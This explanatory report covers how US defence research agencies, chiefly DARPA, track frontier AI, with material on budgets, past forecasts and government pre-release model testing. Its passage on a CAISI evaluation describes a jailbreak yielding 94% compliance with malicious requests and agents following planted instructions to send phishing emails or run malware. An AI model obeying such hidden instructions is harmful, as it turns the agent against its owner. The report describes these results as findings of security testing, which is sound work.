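# How defence research agencies track frontier AI and keep their programmes relevant

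## Why commercial AI is hard for defence research agencies to keep up with

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. On 2 November 2023, the DARPA office that runs much of the agency's work on artificial intelligence (AI) held a Proposers Day, a meeting for people hoping to win research funding, in Arlington, Virginia, and online. The meeting was closed to the press (Intelligence Community News, *DARPA to host I2O Proposers Day*, 2023), but DARPA published the questions and answers. One audience member asked about AI, "How does DARPA maintain relevance when it is that fast paced?"

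Kathleen Fisher, who had headed the office (then called the Information Innovation Office, or I2O) since May 2022, answered the question. She had also worked there as a program manager from 2011 to 2014, according to DARPA's profile *Dr. Kathleen Fisher*. She talked about programmes that can take in new models or stop early, about avoiding work that industry was about to do anyway, and about signs that frontier AI progress was slowing a little. When pressed, she conceded that the office had no perfect answers and said its staff discussed the problem all the time.

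Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and release new ones every few months. A DARPA programme has a set goal, a budget and an end date, and usually lasts for years. By the time it ends, a company may be selling something better than what the programme set out to build.

### What DARPA is for

DARPA gives its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise". It aims to protect the United States from unexpected technical advances that change the military balance, and to surprise adversaries with such advances of its own. The Pentagon set up the agency in response to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union had put into orbit a few months earlier, in October 1957. Matt Turek, then deputy head of DARPA's AI office, discussed Sputnik at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International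 Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He said the surprise was the size of the payload, not necessarily the launch itself, because a rocket that could lift that much could perhaps lift a nuclear weapon too.

Turek's account of Sputnik fits AI fairly well. Companies announce their models, so the Pentagon knows when a new one is released. But a product announcement is a poor guide to what a model can do in the hands of a soldier or an enemy.

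### From an idea to a programme

DARPA has no laboratories of its own and funds research at companies, universities, non-profits and federal laboratories. The Congressional Research Service, in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), counted a little over 200 government employees at the agency, about 100 of them program managers. Program managers stay for three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave each year. DARPA expects them to create new programmes rather than take over existing ones.

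A program manager starts with a hunch that something is possible and that the military would want it. A small study called a seedling often follows, to move the idea, in DARPA's phrase, from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". The head of the office and the director of DARPA then have to agree before the agency publishes a solicitation, a document that sets out the problem and invites proposals. Some solicitations cover a whole office, such as DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2023), which was published five days before the meeting at which Fisher spoke. The program manager can choose to ask outside reviewers about the proposals, whereas a counterpart at the National Science Foundation must. The agency then awards contracts, and the work usually proceeds in phases with measurable targets. The last step is transition, DARPA's word for handing the result to a military user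 or to a company that will maintain it.

MediFor, a programme on detecting doctored images and video, shows how long defence research can take. Turek told the CSIS audience that its first manager, Dave Doermann, began building it in 2015. Research ran from 2016 to 2020, and Turek took over the programme halfway through, in the summer of 2018. Some of the algorithms went to the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon's AI office at the time, for assessment.

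### How the main funder became a small spender

The question from the Proposers Day would have made little sense in the 1960s, when the agency, then called ARPA, was the main source of money for AI research in the United States. Turek dates its first AI spending to the early 1960s, a few years after researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence". Its grants built up the early AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, also began the work that became the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The network carried its first signal, between UCLA and the Stanford Research Institute, in October 1969 (DARPA, *ARPANET*, 2020). The AI office has since gone back to the name it had in Licklider's day, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO).

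For decades afterwards, DARPA funded early versions of technologies that companies then took up. Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, grew out of a DARPA programme of the 2000s. In a webinar that AFCEA covered in *DARPA's Vision*, Rob McHenry, then deputy director, claimed that the agency had played a critical role in every wave of AI. That role is harder to see in the current wave. Turek's history of this wave in the CSIS talk runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network that beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012, through image generators to the language models behind ChatGPT. Turek credited none of these steps to a DARPA programme.

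Companies pulled ahead in AI because language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, and companies could afford to keep adding both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies made 87, or 91.6%. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, while universities working on their own made one. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list does not cover every model, but the companies' share is large enough that some bad picks would not change the overall pattern.

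Adjusted for inflation, DARPA's budget barely changed over 25 years, going from $3.59 billion in fiscal 1996 to $3.50 billion in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has grown since. The Pentagon's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $4.79 billion for fiscal 2026, including $467 million from a separate spending law, and a request of $5.04 billion for fiscal 2027. By comparison, five technology companies expect to spend up to $828 billion in total in 2026 on data centres, chips and other capital goods, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

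| Spender | 2026, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | about 170 |
| Meta | up to 145 |
| SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI | up to 88 |
| Pentagon, all research and development (fiscal year) | 210 |
| DARPA (fiscal year) | 4.8 |

At that rate, the five companies spend the equivalent of DARPA's annual budget about every two days. The comparison is imperfect. Capital spending buys buildings and hardware, much of it to serve paying customers, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. DARPA's budget also has to cover aircraft, biology and microchips. (Turek estimates that about 70% of its programmes involve AI or autonomy, but that is a share of programmes, not of dollars.) In the other direction, the companies' total leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Adjusting for these differences would not close a gap of 170 to 1. If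 only a tenth of the companies' money went into frontier AI, it would still be 17 times DARPA's entire budget.

The agency therefore cannot regain the lead by spending more. Matthew Marge, a program manager in the AI office, treats the gap as an opportunity. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, slides for a research conference in August 2026, he asked what a programme could do if it drew on the $3 trillion "already spent". The slides give no source for that figure.

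### Counting releases against a programme

A chart in the same slides shows the computing power used to train well-known AI systems between 2013 and 2025. Its vertical axis is logarithmic and runs from one petaFLOP, here a million billion arithmetic operations, to a trillion petaFLOPs. The chart includes more than thirty systems, from Word2Vec, a 2013 program that learned associations between words, to Grok-4 and GPT-5. Nearly all come from companies; an obvious exception is Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon.

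Marge followed it with a list of seven highlights:

- January 2025: DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model
- May 2025: the Gödel agent, a research system that modifies itself
- November 2025: Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5
- February 2026: Anthropic's Claude 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Alibaba's Qwen3.5

Marge labelled three of the seven (the Gödel agent, Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. If that label is right, the intervals should shrink further.

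DARPA's archived page *Our Research* says programmes last three to five years on average. An ordinary programme can be compared with these dates by assuming three years of work, the short end of that range, and one year of preparation. The year of preparation is realistic, since at the 2023 Proposers Day another DARPA official complained about new managers who study an idea for a year before they ask for a programme. If the manager began preparing in January 2022, the teams would have started work in January 2023 and finished in December 2025.

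Marge's chart has 18 systems from those four years, four from the year of preparation and 14 from the three years of research. The list adds the Gödel agent, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the research years. That makes 21 systems, 17 of which appeared during the research, or about one every nine weeks. The manager chose the problem before ChatGPT existed, and the teams would have delivered their results after GPT-5 was released.

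The count depends on Marge's choice of names, and another program manager would have chosen others. The chart gives only weak support to Marge's remark that releases "are accelerating", with four names in 2022, five in 2023, four in 2024 and five in 2025. Stanford HAI found slightly fewer notable models in 2025 (95) than in 2024 (98). Possibly the leading companies now replace their own models faster while fewer other organisations make Epoch AI's list. Even a steady five releases a year is far too many for a research plan fixed four years earlier. The resources behind each new model also keep growing. By Stanford HAI's figures, the world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 a year since 2022, a rate that would increase it nearly 120-fold over four years.

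The slides themselves have a smaller lag. Marge presented them on 5 August 2026, but the newest entry on the list dated from February. Staff have to clear such slides for public release, and Marge surely knew of later models. Still, the list had seven highlights in fourteen months, and at that rate a half-year gap would leave out about three.

DARPA expects many of its programmes to fail. McHenry said in the webinar that AFCEA covered that the agency would gladly see 100 programmes fail if once a decade it did something that changed everything. DARPA learns from a failed risky idea that it does not work, which perhaps nobody else would have found out. But if a company builds the same technology first, the agency has paid for something it could have bought, and is left only with what its researchers learned. At least one official at the 2023 meeting thought that, in cyber operations, running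 a programme for a set number of years and then handing over its output was "becoming nonsensical".

### Three different jobs

"Keeping up" can mean knowing what exists, choosing research that companies will not do first, or getting commercial models into use. An agency can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

To keep up with commercial AI, a defence research agency has to find out what the newest models can do, including things their makers have not noticed or advertised. It has only weeks around each release to do this, and companies have been telling outsiders less. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. An agency therefore cannot learn enough from technical reports, and someone has to test the models. Two bodies outside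 DARPA do much of that testing: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

DARPA's core work is choosing research that companies will not do first, so a manager who plans a programme today has to guess what OpenAI or Google will have finished by the time it ends. Even perfect knowledge of today's models would help only a little. Turek, who joined DARPA in 2018 after about ten years helping to run a computer vision team at a small business, told the CSIS audience that he had never been less certain about the right technical approach.

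Getting commercial models into use depends mostly on contracts, security approvals and computer networks, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) plays a large part in this. The research agencies depend on the outcome because a team cannot build on a model it isn't allowed to run. The government itself causes the delay here. Marge contrasted its "multi-year, rigid" purchasing with the six-month cycles of AI Forge, a new DARPA programme that pairs universities with frontier AI companies. At the pace of releases in Marge's list, a model that took two years to buy would be a dozen releases old on delivery.

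## How agencies watch the frontier and how good their forecasts have been

Research agencies learn most of what they know about frontier AI by hiring researchers, holding open meetings, running workshops, scanning published papers and reading intelligence reports. Most of these channels reveal little about what a private company is building until the company announces it. Other bodies test the models directly.

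### Hiring people who were recently in the field

"Everyone is on a clock at DARPA," Matt Turek told the CSIS audience. The turnover regularly brings in program managers with new contacts and a fresh view of the field. Turek said Perri Adams, who designed DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, used her connections to start talks with model companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI later gave the contestants access to their models. Some people return for another term, as Fisher did. She had recently co-written a paper on the threats posed by large language models, according to SC Media's *Kathleen Fisher*.

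This knowledge goes stale quickly. Someone who left a frontier AI company in January 2024 for a four-year term at DARPA would by now be almost three years out of date on the company's internal work. They would have left before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A confidentiality agreement might also stop them from telling colleagues what they had seen.

### Open calls and proposers' days

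In a request for information, an agency publishes questions that anyone may answer, without offering a contract. DARPA issued one in autumn 2024 for a scheme that connects the agency with investors. At a proposers' day, program managers explain what interests them, without committing anyone to anything. *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition* (Murdick, 2010), a set of slides for one such day, warned the audience that nothing they heard would change the requirements in the formal solicitation.

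At the 2023 Proposers Day, for example, an audience member suggested that DARPA's AI office should be working on cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. The office had no such work under way, and DARPA's published answer was to take the case to the program manager who handled quantum research. The office also keeps a call open between meetings. Its November 2025 call let researchers submit short abstracts at any time until November 2026.

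The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, uses the same format. It presented five AI programmes at a proposers' day in January 2026 and released them in April (IARPA, 2026). Its director, Russell Miller, wants the agency to focus on using commercial innovation, according to ExecutiveGov.

The people who answer these calls mostly want research money, so the calls are a good way to find out what universities, small firms and defence contractors can do. Companies that spend as much as DARPA's annual budget every few days have much less reason to answer and describe their plans.

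### Workshops

In 2023 DARPA tried a more intensive approach with AI Forward, a pair of workshops on how to build trustworthy AI. Fisher described them in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023). Applicants answered questions about their background and about which ideas mattered most, and a panel of government AI experts chose 100 people for each workshop, the most the outside facilitators said they could manage. Many others asked to watch, but DARPA refused because it expected passive observers to make the participants disengage.

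Participants started from prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if" and stuck their answers to a wall. Small groups then worked out what would make each idea possible or impossible, while people assigned by DARPA challenged it. The process narrowed about 800 ideas to 35, and the participants wrote three-page papers and recorded ten-minute videos about them. DARPA used the papers to plan three AI Explorations, its name for quick studies of a narrow topic, one more than it had originally planned.

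One recurring idea was to add friction when people work with AI, so that they think about its answers and aren't lulled by its confident tone. A year later, DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), the slides for the office's next meeting, included an AI Exploration on dialogue that avoids "over-trust". This funded project appears to have grown out of the earlier idea.

AI-enabled attacks and keeping AI aligned with human intentions were also popular themes. Both choices look good in late 2026. But Fisher doesn't mention anyone having to estimate when a capability would arrive. The format also favoured popular ideas, since a proposal survived if enough people wanted to keep working on it. An unpopular view that later turned out to be right would probably have been dropped.

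Other workshops have had a similar mix of people. In November 2023, the Army Research Laboratory held a three-day meeting on large pre-trained models with people from the armed services, universities and industry, according to CSIAC's *Research Challenges for LPTMs* (2024). Eight frontier AI companies took part in a DARPA workshop in January 2026. Company staff can correct an agency's misunderstandings at such meetings, but they choose what to disclose.

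### Scanning papers and patents by machine

From 2011 to 2017, IARPA tried to automate this work through a programme called FUSE. Its software read scientific papers and patents in English and Chinese and picked out technical terms whose use seemed about to grow rapidly. Analysts would get a ranked list, with evidence, and decide what to study further. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)* sets out the programme's hypothesis that new technologies leave "discernible traces" in public papers and patents.

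BAE Systems, which led one of the teams, built a scanner called ARBITER. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes more than 200 indicators that the scanner computed. Some counted the organisations using a term each year. Others were based on phrases such as "we used", which suggest that a technology is already in practical use. A statistical model combined several dozen indicators to forecast which terms would become much more common within three years. For English patents, the system found 49% of the terms that did so, and 52% of the terms it picked were right. For Chinese patents, the figures were 47% and 61%. The best indicators measured how fast a term was already spreading, so the scanner mostly identified technologies that were already emerging.

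Is being right half the time any good? FUSE's staff found that hard to settle. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, recount the many measures that the programme tried; Murdick was its first program manager. They ended up with a standard from weather forecasting. Forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that come. The score is

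correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + false alarms + missed storms)

Each correct warning comes with two false alarms and one missed storm, which gives 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1), or 25%.

Klavans and his co-authors then tested their own method. They sorted tens of millions of papers into about 92,000 research communities by which papers cite each other, and forecast which communities would grow exceptionally fast over three years. For computing, starting from 2014, their published rates imply that they made about 258 forecasts, of which 111 were correct, and missed 61 fast-growing communities. Correct forecasts were about 35% of all forecasts and misses combined, well above the equivalent score for storm forecasting.

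Those results leave out every community with fewer than 20 papers in the starting year. When the researchers included the small ones, the score never reached 25%. New fields start small, so the method is weakest where an agency most needs a warning. Eight of the ten computing topics that the method ranked highest for 2014 did grow exceptionally, among them software-defined networks and the internet of things. None of the ten was deep learning, although AlexNet, a deep-learning model, had beaten its rivals two years earlier. Deep-learning topics may have ranked further down, but someone reading the top of the list would have missed the most important development in the field.

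The hypothesis behind FUSE has also weakened. When Klavans and colleagues ran their method on 2018 data, Alphabet published more than any other organisation in three of the ten highest-ranked AI topics. Companies have since become more secretive, and scanning publications cannot detect research that Google decides not to publish.

Between 2013 and 2015 IARPA also ran a prediction market, a site where people in effect bet on what will happen. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers used it to forecast the answers to over 700 questions about technology. Independent testers found it up to 40% better than existing accuracy benchmarks, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*. The market could only produce forecasts on questions someone had thought to ask, such as what Google Glass would cost or whether a DARPA programme would enter its third phase by June 2015. A sister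 programme took the same approach to world events, as FCW's *IARPA unveils work on predictive intelligence* (2014) reported.

AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, which are about what would follow if something else happened first. This matters for DARPA because Turek's usual planning question is conditional: if the agency does nothing, what will happen in five or ten years?

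### Intelligence on foreign AI

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued the memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). In section 4(e) he ordered the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to make foreign AI a priority for collection and analysis. The order covers the whole "technology stack", from chips and data centres through training data and models to finished applications, as well as the uses and policies of foreign AI that threaten US security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State must work out how to share the findings with allies.

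Secret sources could reveal things that papers and product launches would not, such as an unannounced military system. The results are presumably classified, so outsiders can't judge them, but the order itself has some visible weaknesses. Subsection 4(e) has no deadline, although four of the six subsections of section 4 have deadlines of 90 or 120 days. It also doesn't require anyone to pass the findings to DARPA or the other research agencies.

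The director's office also has fewer people for the task. By August 2025 it had cut more than 500 of its roughly 1,850 to 2,000 staff, according to The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025). Defense One reported that two senior Democrats in Congress raised concerns in 2026 about reports of further cuts. The cuts matter less if the CIA and other agencies do most of the collecting, but somebody still has to coordinate it.

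Section 4(e) is also about foreign AI, but the strongest models are American. Marge put DeepSeek R1 "just a few months behind" its American competitors. Intelligence can help an agency judge how far behind a rival is, but it doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic will release next.

### The 2023 predictions three years later

The officials at the 2023 Proposers Day made several predictions about AI while answering questions from the floor. They gave no probabilities and few dates, so grading the predictions takes some judgement. Much of the evidence below comes from the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

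| View in November 2023 | Record to late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress is slowing a little | Roughly true for a year, then progress sped up | Failed |
| There is some breathing space before GPT-5 | GPT-5 took 21 months, but reasoning models came first | Partly held |
| Reinforcement learning is advancing more slowly than transformers | It became a main driver of progress | Out of date |
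| AI will write boilerplate code | It does | Held |
| AI will not automate programming | AI completes software tasks that take people hours | Mostly failed |
| Good programmers will keep their jobs | No large effect on employment yet | Held so far |
| Some very hard problems will resist scaling | Many fell, but not through scaling alone | Cannot yet be judged |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more than "a little bit away" | Three years have passed, and definitions differ | Cannot yet be judged |

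The claim that progress was slowing looked reasonable at first, but progress later sped up. In its November 2024 slides, DARPA summed up the previous year as "Progress, but less flashy", noting that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta had matched GPT-4. Todd describes faster progress since 2024, and in August 2026 Marge, from the same DARPA office, told an audience that releases were accelerating.

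Fisher expected a wait for GPT-5 because production problems at the chipmaker TSMC had held up supplies of the H100, the Nvidia chip that companies used to train models. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, though outsiders can't easily check whether chips were the reason. But on 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. The pause before a new kind of model appeared had therefore lasted ten months, and the name "GPT-5" was the wrong sign to watch for.

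Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using rewards. The remark that it was advancing more slowly than transformers, the design behind language models, was fair in 2023. It was a bad guide to what came next because companies combined the two, as OpenAI did when it trained o1 with reinforcement learning.

An official at the session found it "inconceivable" that good programmers would be out of work in the foreseeable future, but conceded that this might be too optimistic. The evaluation group METR measures AI by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete, most of which are in software. By April 2026 the best models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person three hours, which is far beyond boilerplate code. But programmers also decide what to build and deal with other people, and Todd sees no large effect of AI on employment so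 far.

The prediction about hard problems is the most difficult to grade. One of the examples was the halting problem. Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. That example will hold, but it has little bearing on what useful things AI will be able to do. DARPA's 2024 slides were more specific. They listed planning and reasoning as "hard problems", cited a study in which only 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and claimed that language models were memorising arithmetic instead of learning it. By September 2026 AI was scoring 94% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. That month AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

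Whether this counts against the officials depends on what "scaling" means. Turek described it to CSIS as building larger models and feeding them more data, and he thought better algorithms would be critical too. On that definition he was right, since much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking time. But companies also scaled up those methods by using more computing power. On this broader definition, scaling solved many of the problems DARPA had listed as hard.

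In the 2024 slides, DARPA also graded seven predictions it had made the previous year about what industry would do. Two had come true: models now handle images and audio as well as text, and can draw on outside databases and tools. Two had partly come true, including one about false and harmful answers that was graded "Yes, but brittle", and two were in progress. The prediction that models would keep learning as developers added new data had not come true. Few government offices publish such assessments. The grades suggest that the AI office was better at predicting what companies would attempt than how fast they would succeed.

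The failed prediction was unusual in being too optimistic about industry. In 2023 Fisher said that DARPA was not working on how to add new information to language models, because companies would work on it as soon as they could. A year later, according to the slides, there was "no great solution" from anyone. An agency that leaves problems to industry also risks this kind of mistake, since a problem can go unsolved while everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with it.

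In the same slides, DARPA was too cautious about how much companies could spend. It called the resources that leading models needed "unsustainably high" and thought that even the richest companies might hit practical limits. One of its examples was $10 billion of chips at Meta, whose capital spending for 2026 alone may be 14 times that.

### How other forecasters did

DARPA was not alone in underestimating AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

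Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought models would take until the end of 2026 to reach METR's three-hour mark, but models passed it in April. The worst error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have done it in less than two years.

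Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which AI beat within months. He attributed his early errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which often led him to forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also said he had misread percentages. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high one.

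"Almost everyone" is a bit strong, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey about the same kind of tests, and the typical forecaster did well. The median guess for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. These forecasters expected a higher score for 2025 than Todd did for 2026, so an agency's choice of forecasters matters a lot. Their one bad miss was on hacking, which is important to defence agencies. They guessed 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of that skill.

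Some people forecast AI capabilities well by extending trend lines. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits their success to taking such graphs seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. They did much worse on politics and geopolitics, which Nardo expects to matter more from now on. Strategic surprise depends on both capabilities and politics, because a new capability changes the military balance only when somebody decides to use it.

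### Why insiders misjudge the pace

DARPA's officials talk to the best researchers in the field but were still too slow, largely because they see models late. Companies test and use new models internally before releasing them, and may have stronger models that they never release. In November 2023, the month before Google released Gemini, Fisher didn't know whether the company had managed to build planning into it. "We lack full transparency," she said.

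Relying on published research adds another delay, because academics need months to test a model and write up the results, and a government office needs more time to turn those results into a strategy. By then the findings may describe a model that hardly anyone uses. The GPT-4 result in DARPA's slides of November 2024 concerned a model that had been on sale for 20 months, and the slides' evidence that nobody could reliably control models came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The slides also link to newspaper articles, social media posts and the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. As with Marge's slides, though, the staff may have known more than they showed.

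Company leaders see unreleased models, which might explain why their forecasts came closest. But they also have products to sell and investors to impress, so perhaps they are always optimistic and happened to make these forecasts when progress was fast. Eighteen months is too short a record to tell which explanation is right. DARPA's officials may instead underestimate progress, since a research agency needs problems that industry won't solve, and officials looking for such problems may be slow to notice when industry solves one.

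Turek thought it was difficult to predict the trajectory of AI with any certainty. He told the CSIS audience that DARPA should therefore hedge its portfolio across various outcomes, including the possibility, which he doubted, that large language models would lead to broadly intelligent systems.

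## Testing frontier models before and after release

DARPA's officials didn't know in November 2023 what Google was about to release. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let another part of the government, a small Commerce Department office now called CAISI, test their new models before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

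The work became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic did not release it publicly, but shared it with 150 organisations in cyber defence so that they could fix the flaws first. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in late April that the NSA and CAISI had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, did not.

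### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, in the text printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a system for the most capable models. It has five parts:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of how good a model is at hacking, and choose a threshold.
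2. The NSA director decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. Developers can ask whether a model they are still working on would count. If it would, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.
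5. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

In the order's third step, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public might get it later still. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. (The Pentagon's target of putting new commercial models into use within 30 days is separate.) An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

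The benchmark covers only hacking. A model could be far ahead of its rivals at designing pathogens or planning a military operation and still fall below the threshold. Trump's order also doesn't mention DARPA. DARPA officials may see results through Pentagon colleagues, but nobody has to send them any. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agencies must carry out the order with their existing budgets, and that the resources for building the benchmark are unclear.

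### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. Two days later a White House official said they had met the deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the benchmark and its threshold secret, but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration still had not published the framework on 13 October.

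On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) also listed Microsoft and several smaller companies. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but a source told her that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

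Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from such sources. It apparently applies to models that are closed (the developer does not release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model), state of the art and a risk to national security. Nolan's source said the last two terms had no clear definition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own staff can make only limited use of it.

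That last rule could matter a lot. The America First Policy Institute estimated that in early 2026, models used only inside the companies were about two months ahead of public ones. If developers hand over only nearly finished models, their staff could have been using a model for a month before the government's 30 days begin. Limits on staff access would close this gap during the review, but not before it.

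At an event in Maryland on 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). He did not name any participating companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing it on classified networks. An ordinary subscription would tell the agency little about a model before its release. The agency can also lose access, as parts of it temporarily did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls.

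### What CAISI and the NSA each do

CAISI is the companies' usual point of contact. When NIST (2026) announced further agreements in May, it explained that developers often give CAISI models with weakened or removed safeguards. Testers can then measure what a model can do, even if the version on sale would refuse to do it. Experts from across the government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The taskforce is probably the most direct route for a defence researcher who wants to try an unreleased model. CAISI is also involved in DARPA's AI Forge programme.

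The NSA has expertise in hacking and codebreaking that CAISI can't match. The NSA's AI Security Center does mainly protective work. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June, makes the centre the NSA's channel for working with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this work could include joint testing and research, shared intelligence, and technical help.

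In May, while officials were drafting the order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The final text gives the NSA the leading role and Commerce only a consulting role, through NIST.

CAISI has published some of its work, including *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), which shows what a government test can add to a company's announcement. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other agencies. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them.

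The gap in ability was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was much wider. When CAISI sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak (wording that gets round a model's safeguards), the updated R1 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. CAISI also planted hostile instructions in material that the models read while working as agents. Agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow these instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware inside the simulation.

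The hijacking result is more useful to a military buyer than the jailbreak result, because an agent that obeys an enemy's hidden instructions is a danger to its owner. The jailbreak result matters less because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to drop its refusals, so better refusals would hardly stop a hostile government. The evaluation also quickly became outdated, as DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week that CAISI published its results.

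Later evaluations may not be made public. In June 2026, days after the order, news reports claimed that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, addressed the reports in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If CAISI did stop, cleared officials can presumably still read the results, but the university teams and small firms that do much of DARPA's research would lose one of their few independent sources.

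### How Britain's hardest tests fell

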